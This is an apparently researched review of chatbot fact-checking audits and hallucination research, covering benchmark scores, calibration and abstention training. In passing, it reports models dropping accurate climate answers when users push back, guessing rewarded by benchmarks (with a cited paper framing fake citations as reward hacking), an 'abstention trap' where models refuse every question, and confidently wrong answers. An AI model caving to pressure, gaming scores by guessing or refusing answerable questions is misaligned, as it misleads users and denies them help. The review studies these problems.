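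The count of factual errors combines serious and trivial ones. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one false claim in 25% of Gemini's answers, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. Some errors were small, such as share prices off by a few dollars or market dates off by a day. A more serious error, and one more likely to change someone's view of health policy, was Gemini's claim that premiums for Affordable Care Act health plans in Arkansas would rise by 65% to 67% in 2026, when the approved average increase was about 22%.

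For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, asked six models about voting in the United States. It judged that 12% of the answers could meaningfully mislead voters and affect their ability to vote. Another 16% were accurate but left out something useful, such as a deadline or the options for proving identity. GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark, which twice gave the date of the November election as the 4th instead of the 3rd.

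### Why the rates differ

| Audit | Questions | Failure rate | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 false claims, each in neutral, leading and malicious form | 35% | Repeating the claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 false state-backed narratives, each in neutral and leading form | About 25% | Anything short of a clear debunk |
| EBU, 2025 | 30 core news questions | 45% | Any significant problem, including poor sourcing |
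| Bloomberg Government on Forum AI, May 2026 | Election questions | 36% | At least one factual error |
| ISD, September 2026 | Questions about voting in the US | 12% | Potential to mislead a voter |

The wording of the prompts alone could produce differences this large. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims for 15% of neutral questions, 30% of leading ones and 60% of malicious requests. NewsGuard's method would give it a score of 35%, although a person asking in good faith would be misled much less often. NewsGuard argues that the mixture reflects real users, who include people who want their assumptions confirmed and propagandists who want articles written. That is a good reason to test all three, but reporting the three rates separately would be more useful. A charity worker checking a hateful claim before answering it will ask something like NPR's questions, so NPR's result is the better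 guide to that use.

The age of a claim also matters. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading and warns that repeating the test weeks later will probably give different answers, because chatbots will have found the debunks by then. Some of NPR's narratives were seven months old when the researchers asked about them. Forum AI's results fit this pattern, with errors in 26% of answers to questions of lasting interest and 44% of answers about breaking news, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*.

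NewsGuard and NPR tested only false stories, so neither audit measures how often chatbots reject true claims. A chatbot that called every story false would get a perfect score from both, just as the model in the first section scored well on accuracy by labelling all ten claims false. Rejecting true claims is a problem when answering hateful messages, because they often attach a false conclusion to an accurate statistic, and a reply that denies the statistic is easy to refute.

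Chatbots may also do worse in other languages than results in English suggest. NPR asked all its questions in English. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six chatbots on the day's news from six regional BBC services and found that they performed worse in Hindi. Even for news in other languages, the chatbots relied mostly on English-language sources and cited English Wikipedia more than any other site.

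Most of these audits score only the first answer to a single question, but real users often ask follow-up questions. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) reports that in research backed by UNESCO and University College London, all 15 models eventually abandoned accurate answers about the climate when users pushed back. A follow-up question can also help. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again and summarise them, and that the second answer is usually better. His request, unlike insisting on a false claim, doesn't tell the chatbot which conclusion the user wants.

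## How well do models match professional fact-checkers' verdicts?

In a test on claims from early 2026, the best models with web search agreed with fact-checkers on the broad verdict about nine times in ten. On a seven-level scale, they agreed six or seven times in ten. Unlike the NewsGuard and NPR audits, tests against fact-checkers' published verdicts include true and partly true claims as well as false ones.

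### The PolitiFact test

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, got much worse results from older models. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek about 6,100 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. Each model saw the claim and who made it, then chose one of PolitiFact's six labels: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false, or "pants on fire", for falsehoods that are also ridiculous. It could also answer "not enough information".

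| Macro F1, six labels | Memory only | Own web search | Curated summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | not tested | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 |

Answering from memory, GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's label on 27% of the claims. A program that called every claim "false" would have matched 31%, since PolitiFact gave that label to 1,931 of the 6,137 claims. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, beat their ordinary counterparts in three of four comparisons, by 0.06 on average. In the fourth, the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.03 lower than the ordinary version.

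Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by about 0.35, but slightly lowered the scores of both Gemini models that had it. One of those two Gemini models linked to a source in only 14 answers and the other in none, which suggests their searches found little they could use.

The GPT models cited PolitiFact most often, along with other fact-checkers, Wikipedia, the Associated Press, CNN and government sites. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, NewsGuard rates nearly 99% of the cited sources as generally credible. The sources leaned left, even without PolitiFact. DeVerna and colleagues measured this lean by which party's supporters had shared links to each site on Twitter, so the measure describes a site's audience and doesn't show that the cited articles were slanted. They leave open whether the lean comes from the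 models, the search systems or the supply of reliable sources. A reply that cites only these sites may not persuade readers who distrust them.

### What the curated summaries gave away

For the curated evidence, the researchers had GPT-3.5 summarise 24,451 PolitiFact articles, then gave each model the three, six or nine summaries closest to the claim. The best scores rose to about 0.9. DeVerna and colleagues concluded that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by their ability to reason about it.

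Every summary in the experiment ended with PolitiFact's verdict. In 98% of cases where models received six summaries, one of the six was about the claim they were judging. A model only had to recognise that summary and copy its label. The high scores therefore measure retrieval and matching, and they are a poor guide to how models would handle a claim that nobody has checked. A fairer test of reasoning would give models summaries of the evidence without the verdicts.

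With search, GPT-4o linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers, so part of its large gain came from finding the published verdict.

Matching is still useful because false claims keep coming back. But it can go wrong when a claim has several versions, as the one about Canadian protests did. A model that applied the Associated Press's "false" verdict to the message in Martone and colleagues' dataset would be using a verdict on a different claim.

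### Newer models on newer claims

DeVerna and colleagues published the final version of their study in July 2026, but the models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer ones. Its benchmark draws on 104 fact-checking organisations and 54 languages, includes claims with images and videos, and grows by 1,000 claims every quarter. Every tested model's training data ended before the claims from the first quarter of 2026 appeared. In one condition, models could search the web, but the researchers excluded all sources published after the claim, including the fact-check itself.

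Each claim has a score from −1 to +1 instead of a label. A score of +1 means the claim is acceptable as presented, and −1 means it is false, leaves out crucial context or uses an image or video misleadingly. Zero means there is not enough information to decide. The researchers divided this scale into three levels for a coarse comparison and seven for a fine one.

| Agreement with the benchmark's verdict | Three levels, memory | Three levels, search | Seven levels, memory | Seven levels, search |
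|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 90.5% | 60.3% | 67.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 89.6% | 30.1% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 82.9% | 58.9% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 77.1% | 12.8% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 59.6% | 25.4% | 38.4% |

GPT-4o, the best-performing model with search in the PolitiFact test, trails Claude Opus 4.6 by 30 points here, so much of the poor performance in the older study is probably due to the age of the models. Opus 4.6 also gained 27 points from search without access to the fact-checks. Strong models can evidently work out many verdicts from ordinary evidence, so the claim that they "require" curated context looks out of date. AI companies have since released stronger models than any in the table.

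Rothermel and colleagues prefer the mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight. If a model gives a score of +1 when the right score is −1, the difference is 2 and the squared error is 4. Opus 4.6 with search had a mean squared error of 0.18, the same as if it had completely reversed one verdict in 22 and got the rest exactly right. Gemini 3 Flash was slightly more accurate but had a mean squared error of 0.28, equivalent to about one reversal in 15. The researchers consider 0.1, or one reversal in 40, a reasonable upper limit for acceptable fact-checking, and every model's error was higher.

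The benchmark also has weaknesses. Fact-checkers rarely confirm true claims, so GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about half of the benchmark's claims by correcting false ones. Four language models also turned the fact-checkers' articles into scores, and the researchers discarded claims whose scores differed widely. This makes the scores more reliable but probably removes some of the hardest claims.

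*Althea* (2026), a paper about a fact-checking assistant, includes a comparison of AI tools that is closer to everyday use. ChatGPT with GPT-5 reached the right verdict on all ten claims, while Google's AI Mode missed one and Perplexity missed two. Ten claims are too few to rank the tools.

### True claims and new claims

Many models call claims false too often. Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a mean squared error of 0.05 on the false or misleading claims in VeriTaS and 1.21 on the acceptable ones. Search narrowed this gap and closed it for Opus 4.6, which had errors of 0.20 on false or misleading claims and 0.16 on acceptable ones.

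OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini showed a similar bias when researchers asked it to rate how misleading claims checked by PolitiFact were, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026). Its average rating was 0.92 for claims that PolitiFact had rated false and 0.66 for those PolitiFact had rated true. The model put PolitiFact's categories in the right order but still rated true claims as fairly misleading.

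New claims are harder than old ones for a model without search. In VeriTaS, the average squared error rose from roughly 0.6 for claims that appeared before a model's training data ended to more than 0.8 for later ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error more than doubled, from about 0.3 to over 0.7. A test that uses old claims therefore overstates how well a model would do on new ones. A test that uses new claims can have the same problem. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that some new claims concern historical events or established policies, which a model can judge from older facts.

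Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, found the opposite pattern in older models. GPT-4o was right on 80% of the later claims and 73% of the earlier ones. They suggest that the models may judge claims partly by style and plausibility, or that OpenAI kept updating them after the official cutoff date. The mix of claims could also contribute to the difference between the studies, because VeriTaS has equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable claims in every quarter, while Saju and colleagues took claims as fact-checkers had published them. If false claims became more common over time, a model biased towards "false" would appear to improve.

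### How much of the error comes from the labels?

PolitiFact's definitions leave room for judgement. A mostly true claim is accurate but "needs clarification or additional information", while a half-true one is partially accurate but "leaves out important details". Two careful people could easily disagree about which of these ratings a claim deserves.

In *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues measured the effect of the number of labels by asking models to judge the same 17,856 PolitiFact claims with five, three and two labels. Their best model was Llama 3.3 70B with web search results that excluded well-known fact-checking sites.

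| Labels | Macro F1 from guessing | Macro F1 of the best model | Share of the possible improvement over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.20 | 0.35 | 19% |
| Three | 0.33 | 0.55 | 33% |
| Two | 0.50 | 0.75 | 49% |

Scores rise with fewer labels partly because a guess is more likely to be right. The last column adjusts for this, and the model still did much better with two labels than with five. Its share of wrong verdicts fell from about 60% to 27%.

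Search results raised Llama 3.3's macro F1 by only 0.02 to 0.04, while GPT-4o gained 0.50 when it could find PolitiFact's articles. The comparison is loose because the models differ and Llama 3.3 worked from short search snippets, but it fits the suspicion that GPT-4o was often finding PolitiFact's verdict rather than reaching its own.

The VeriTaS results give a more current estimate of how the number of verdict levels affects agreement. With search, Opus 4.6 missed the benchmark's verdict on 39% of claims on a seven-level scale, but on only 10% on a three-level scale. Roughly three quarters of its mismatches on the seven-level scale were therefore differences of degree.

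Human annotators also did worse on the finer scale. Scoring 204 VeriTaS claims by the same procedure as the labelling models, they agreed with the benchmark on 97.5% of claims at three levels but only 69% at seven. Gemini 3 Flash's 67% at seven levels is close to the human figure, which leaves little room to measure improvement. The gap at three levels, 90.5% against 97.5%, is more meaningful. Some of it may come from missing evidence, because the annotators' procedure used the fact-checkers' articles, which the tested models did not have.

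Even studies that use only the labels true and false can score the same answer differently. Sahitaj and colleagues counted half-true claims as true, while Saju and colleagues counted them as false. Writing about medical claims in *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe verdict labels as inherently subjective and argue that fact-checking should be a conversation with the person asking.

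Labels for unclear evidence are even harder to get right. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) note that no system in an earlier competition scored above 0.1 on either "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence", two of the labels in the dataset they used. In their own experiment, models judged 300 claims from evidence that people had collected, mixed with irrelevant passages. A model with 9 billion parameters matched 186 verdicts, and a model from the same family with 27 billion matched 156. The larger model declined to decide far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide.

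### Fact-check requests on X

Professional fact-checkers also disagree with one another, and research on the social network X gives some idea of how often. Users can ask whether a post is true by tagging Perplexity or xAI's chatbot, Grok, under it. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted about 1.67 million such requests in English between February and September 2025.

In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's matched 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) summarises a later version of the study, in which three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3's ratings matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

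Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker nearly as often as another fact-checker would. Its verdicts aren't necessarily nearly as good, because the agreement rate counts all mismatches equally. Two professionals may differ only in their choice of label, as PolitiFact and FactCheck.org did over the Ontario bill, while a model may differ because it has invented a fact.

Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false, so at least one of them must have been wrong. These errors matter because, in an experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading the bots' fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies.

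Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Republicans and Democrats can therefore get different verdicts on the same doubtful post.

Wack and Warren examined a sample of 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51% true. In DeVerna and colleagues' PolitiFact sample, only a quarter of the claims were true or mostly true. If Grok's verdicts are roughly right, tests built from published fact-checks contain too few true claims to represent what people ask about. A model biased toward rating claims false would then do worse in practice than in those tests.

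Grok's verdicts can't be assumed correct, though. Wack and Warren checked a sample with Perplexity's search model. Excluding posts Perplexity couldn't resolve, its verdicts matched 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Agreement was much lower on claims Grok rated mixed. Of the 167 that Perplexity could resolve, it rated 100 accurate.

30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 10% offered no evidence. Someone who wants to use an answer without a specific source in a public reply has to find the evidence themselves.

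Grok may also be displacing human fact-checking. X users write corrections and vote on them through a system called Community Notes. The number of notes, contributors and ratings all fell below the expected trend in the three months after Grok's launch, according to a working paper by Zhou and Hou described in Indicator, a publication that covers online deception.

### When the strongest models disagree

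Better models and web search don't remove these disagreements. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by the fact-checking company Lenz, asked five frontier models to judge 1,000 claims that users had submitted to its platform. All five could search the web, and they chose from five verdicts ranging from true to false. On the 997 claims with usable answers from every model, the models did not all give the same verdict on 63%. Lenz has a commercial interest in showing that people shouldn't rely on a single chatbot, although it has published its data.

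Most of the disagreements were small. The models split between neighbouring labels on 40% of the claims, and their furthest-apart verdicts differed by two or more steps on 23%. They were unanimous on about half of the claims that were clearly true or clearly false, but on about one in ten of those with verdicts in between.

The five models disagreed on 63% of the claims. If each claim has one correct label, at least one model was wrong on each of those claims, so at least 12.6% of all the verdicts were wrong. The study has no answer key, so we can't tell which verdicts were wrong, and the true figure could be much higher because the models may share mistakes even when they all agree.

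The models' stated confidence was little help in spotting doubtful verdicts. They rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 in 76% of their answers, far more often than they all agreed. Asking a second model can therefore reveal that a verdict is doubtful even when the first model was confident in it.

### Languages, regions and declining to answer

Saju and colleagues tested five older models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages, asking them to answer "true", "false" or "no verdict". GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73%, but this figure excludes the claims for which it answered "no verdict".

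| Per 100 claims | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 15 | 43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 58 | 25 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 32 | 10 |

GPT-4o gave both the fewest right answers and the fewest wrong answers of these three models. A model that declines to judge 43% of claims might be useless to a newsroom with hundreds to sort.

GPT-3.5's error rate varied widely with the language of the claim. It was wrong on about 50% of the claims in Serbian, 46% in Arabic and 42% in Polish, but on only 17% in German and 13% in Dutch. The claims themselves differed between languages, so these gaps don't measure language ability alone. GPT-3.5 was also wrong on 41% of claims stated as facts, compared with 21% of those expressed as opinions, which is a problem for anyone checking hateful posts that rely on supposed statistics.

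In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of middle labels by using only claims that fact-checkers had rated clearly true or clearly false. They tested nine models on 5,000 of these claims in 47 languages, mostly with simple questions such as "Is this true?" in the claim's language. Accuracy was up to 4.3% lower for Portuguese and Hindi claims than for English ones. For five of the models, it was 6% to 12% lower for claims about the Global South than for claims about the Global North. Most of the larger models also gave definite verdicts 22% to 28% less often on Global South claims.

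The newer models in VeriTaS show a smaller language gap. With search, Opus 4.6 had a squared error of 0.17 in English and 0.19 in other languages. GPT-5.2 still had a larger gap, at 0.26 and 0.39. But an average over all other languages can hide poor results in the smaller ones.

In Qazi and colleagues' study, the small models usually gave a definite verdict but were often wrong. Llama-2 7B gave one on up to 88% of claims and was right about 60% of the time, which means roughly 35 wrong verdicts per 100 claims. GPT-4o was right on up to 89% of its definite verdicts but gave them on fewer than 40% of claims, which means four or five wrong verdicts per 100 claims. Organisations with little money tend to use small models, so they get the less reliable verdicts.

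Qazi and colleagues compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which less competent people overestimate their ability. The comparison is weak, because the study measured how often a model gave a definite answer, which depends partly on how its developer trained it to hedge. A model can also be accurate without hedging so much. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview gave a definite verdict on 72% of the claims and was right on 84% of those.

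## Why do models state falsehoods instead of saying they do not know?

Training leaves a model with gaps in its knowledge, and most tests then reward it for guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, proposed this explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They published a revised version with new experiments in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Their explanation covers many errors but not all. Models also repeat outdated facts and go along with false assumptions in questions.

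In the preprint's opening example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the real date is in autumn.

### Errors that begin in pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained this way would state falsehoods even if everything it read were true, because producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one.

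The proof imagines a quiz. Half of its items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to sort them. Any language model can take this quiz. It computes the probability that it would produce each statement, and calls the statement valid if that probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The bound is then:

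error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the quiz it gets wrong) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, compares how often the model produces statements above the cut-off with how often they occur in real text. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small.

Both kinds of mistake on the quiz lead to false output. If the model classifies an error as valid, it has given that error a probability above the cut-off and will sometimes produce it. If it classifies a valid statement as invalid, it has given that statement too little probability, and most of the missing probability goes to errors because they far outnumber valid statements. The factor of 2 arises because each type of item makes up half of the quiz.

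If a person's birthday never appeared in training, the model has no information to separate the one right date from the 364 wrong ones. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so it classifies every date as invalid. It correctly rejects the false dates but also rejects the true one, which gives a quiz error rate of 50%. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches how often a model that picks a date at random is wrong.

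Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn, so it rarely gets them wrong. Birthdays have no pattern. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. (With a billion training examples, the smaller terms in the full formula lower this to about 19%.)

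The reasoning behind the bound comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. A high share of facts that appear only once is therefore a sign that the model has never seen many others like them, and it has no way to work those out. The bound doesn't show that a model forgets what it has read once.

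This makes models less reliable for checking obscure claims. Few documents record how many seats the sponsors of Ontario's protest bill held, or what its clause on peaceful protest says, and a model that has never read them can still write a plausible answer. Models are also known for inventing academic references, even though these usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest this may be because a neural network stores such details less reliably than a database would. How often models invent references also depends on the subject. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a test on scientific topics with a broad consensus, in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's references were invented.

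The proof also assumes error-free training text, but real training text is full of rumours. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory did not separate true statements from false ones, since it counted anything in the document distribution as a fact. A model can learn a popular falsehood about a minority in the same way it learns the name of a capital city.

### Why guessing pays

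Developers could correct much of this in post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage developers from doing so. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model is 30% sure of an answer, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever there is any chance of being right.

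Nine of the ten influential benchmarks in the review score this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 and a helpful answer with factual errors might earn 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and models, so models keep guessing.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions.

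| SimpleQA | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini by accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models that only right answers would count, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and scored higher, at 21.8% to o4-mini's 20.2%.

The classic remedy is a penalty for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right gains on average by answering if

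*p* > (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *t*) gives *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. So it pays to answer only when confidence is above the threshold. For the model that is 30% confident, the rule works out like this:

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Average score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 | Abstain |
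| 0.75 | 3 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 | Abstain |

The preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which the *Nature* version corrects to 3. The AA-Omniscience net score uses the rule in the middle row.

Half-true claims fit this scheme badly because "right", "wrong" and "don't know" leave out useful answers in between. Suppose a model gives a claim a 45% chance of being half true, 40% of being mostly false and 15% of being true. No single label reaches a threshold of 75%, so the model should abstain. But it is 85% sure that the claim is at least partly wrong, which a reader would want to know. Kalai and colleagues allow for this by asking for the most useful response that meets the threshold, though a benchmark that accepts only exact labels would give that response no credit.

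### What happens when the question states the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust to the stakes. They tested this on SimpleQA in February 2026 with four frontier models. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree.

| | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Net score | Net score, penalty stated | Net score, penalty stated, with safeguard |
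|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The net score here subtracts one point for each error. The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cares about accuracy rankings has a reason to leave it out. But when the penalty was stated and counted, the safeguard raised all four models' net scores.

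The fourth column interests me less as an argument about benchmarks than as a fact about the models.

Stating the penalty raised all four net scores without any retraining, so some of the guessing was avoidable. But at penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the safeguard still scored below zero, so it would have done better by refusing every question.

### Objections to the account

Some researchers hold that hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable standard of truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer, but that hallucination is avoidable in principle because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program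 that uses a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be no use to a fact-checker. The practical problem is how many questions a model has to decline before its errors become tolerable.

Wei Xing, writing in The Conversation, objects that better benchmarks won't change the business incentives, because users want confident answers and estimating uncertainty takes more computation. The *Nature* experiment supports the point about computation, since the safeguard needs three model calls per question instead of one. The claim that users want confident answers looks weaker now that Google has released Gemini 4 Argon, which seldom guesses.

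A more serious problem is that models can be confident and wrong. *HACK* (2025) found that when models hallucinated despite having the relevant knowledge, 9% to 43% of the hallucinations came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. A confidence threshold does not catch these errors. They will also make up a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve, since *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) notes that once models express uncertainty more often, the errors left are mostly confident ones.

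*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the narrower criticism that Kalai and colleagues blame both missing knowledge and bad incentives without separating the two by experiment. One way to separate them is to change the reward while keeping the model the same.

### Training a model to abstain

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports early results from training copies of Qwen3-14B, an open model, with two kinds of reward. One gave a point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, as most benchmarks do, and the other penalized errors. Both copies were then scored on new questions with a penalty for errors. The copy trained with penalties averaged 0.03 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and −0.04 on a second set, NQ-Open. The other copy averaged −0.13 and −0.35. The reward clearly affected the scores, as Kalai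 and colleagues predicted, but on NQ-Open even the better copy did worse than a program that never answers.

The main experiment compared further training of this kind with a separate selector that learns to predict which answers are right and withholds the doubtful ones.

| Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong, of those answered | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
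| Told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Filtered by its own adjusted confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Filtered by the trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector let more answers through than the confidence filter, and fewer of them were wrong. But the selector was trained on TriviaQA questions, and on NQ-Open it still scored below zero. The error rates are somewhat too high because grading required an exact match, and a review of 150 responses found 40 correct answers marked wrong. Correcting these grades didn't change the result on TriviaQA.

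Further training of the model itself gave no consistent gain. The training used reinforcement learning, which samples several responses to a question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If every sampled response is an answer, raising the threshold lowers all their rewards equally, so training does not push a model that never abstains to start abstaining. *KARL* (2026) describes the opposite problem, an "abstention trap", under fixed rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Most answers are wrong early in training, so abstaining earns more on average. Once every response is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and training does not push the model to answer again.

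Newer methods vary the reward. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search, starts from a reward for declining equal to 1 minus the model's estimated chance of success on that question, so answering has the higher expected reward when that chance is above 50%. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward according to the sampled responses, and it beat fixed rewards on 17 of 31 datasets without losing accuracy. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for abstaining controls a trade-off between accuracy and hallucination, so whoever trains the model still has to decide how many right answers to give up.

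### Does stated confidence track accuracy?

The threshold rule works only if a model is calibrated, meaning that, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Current models often fall well short of this, and greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 frontier models how confident they were and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several did worse than a random baseline.

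How well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy differs between developers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the ordinary condition and mildly overconfident when the researchers buried the evidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested a narrower task, guessing which answer a 17-year-old had written. For five of six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong.

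The largest gap between estimated and actual success comes from mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only 10%. This is an extreme case because the model picked problems on which its estimates were high, which favours overestimates.

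Models state falsehoods partly because the confidence they report doesn't reflect the better information they hold internally. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity, but stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the stated figure to match the internal signal made calibration four to seven times better. Post-training may cause this mismatch. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, according to results that Kalai and colleagues reproduce.

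Fact-checking shows the same pattern, at least in older models. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on scientific claims. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap was 23.5 percentage points with stated confidence, the only kind chatbot users see, and 12.9 with a measure that combined the probabilities of the words "true" and "false" with the consistency of the model's reasons.

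### Knowledge that has gone out of date

Kalai and colleagues' proof treats each statement as permanently valid or invalid, but facts change. If a model was trained on thousands of documents that name the holder of some office, its confidence in that name is justified until the person resigns. After that the model is wrong, and nothing in its stored knowledge marks the fact as old. A penalty for errors won't help much, because the model has no basis for lowering its confidence.

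In Rothermel and colleagues' tests without search, models made larger errors on claims that appeared after their training data ended. Sometimes the training data doesn't cover an event, which could at least prompt the model to abstain, and sometimes the model's information is out of date. A test that compared facts that changed after the cutoff with facts that stayed the same would separate these causes better. Full Fact's daily questions come closer to this, since its staff caught some changes that chatbots had missed, but a chatbot that searches the web may have taken the old figure from an old page rather than from its training data.

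Recent claims run into both problems. A model whose training ended before Ontario's protest bill lapsed may still treat it as pending.

### False premises and users' beliefs

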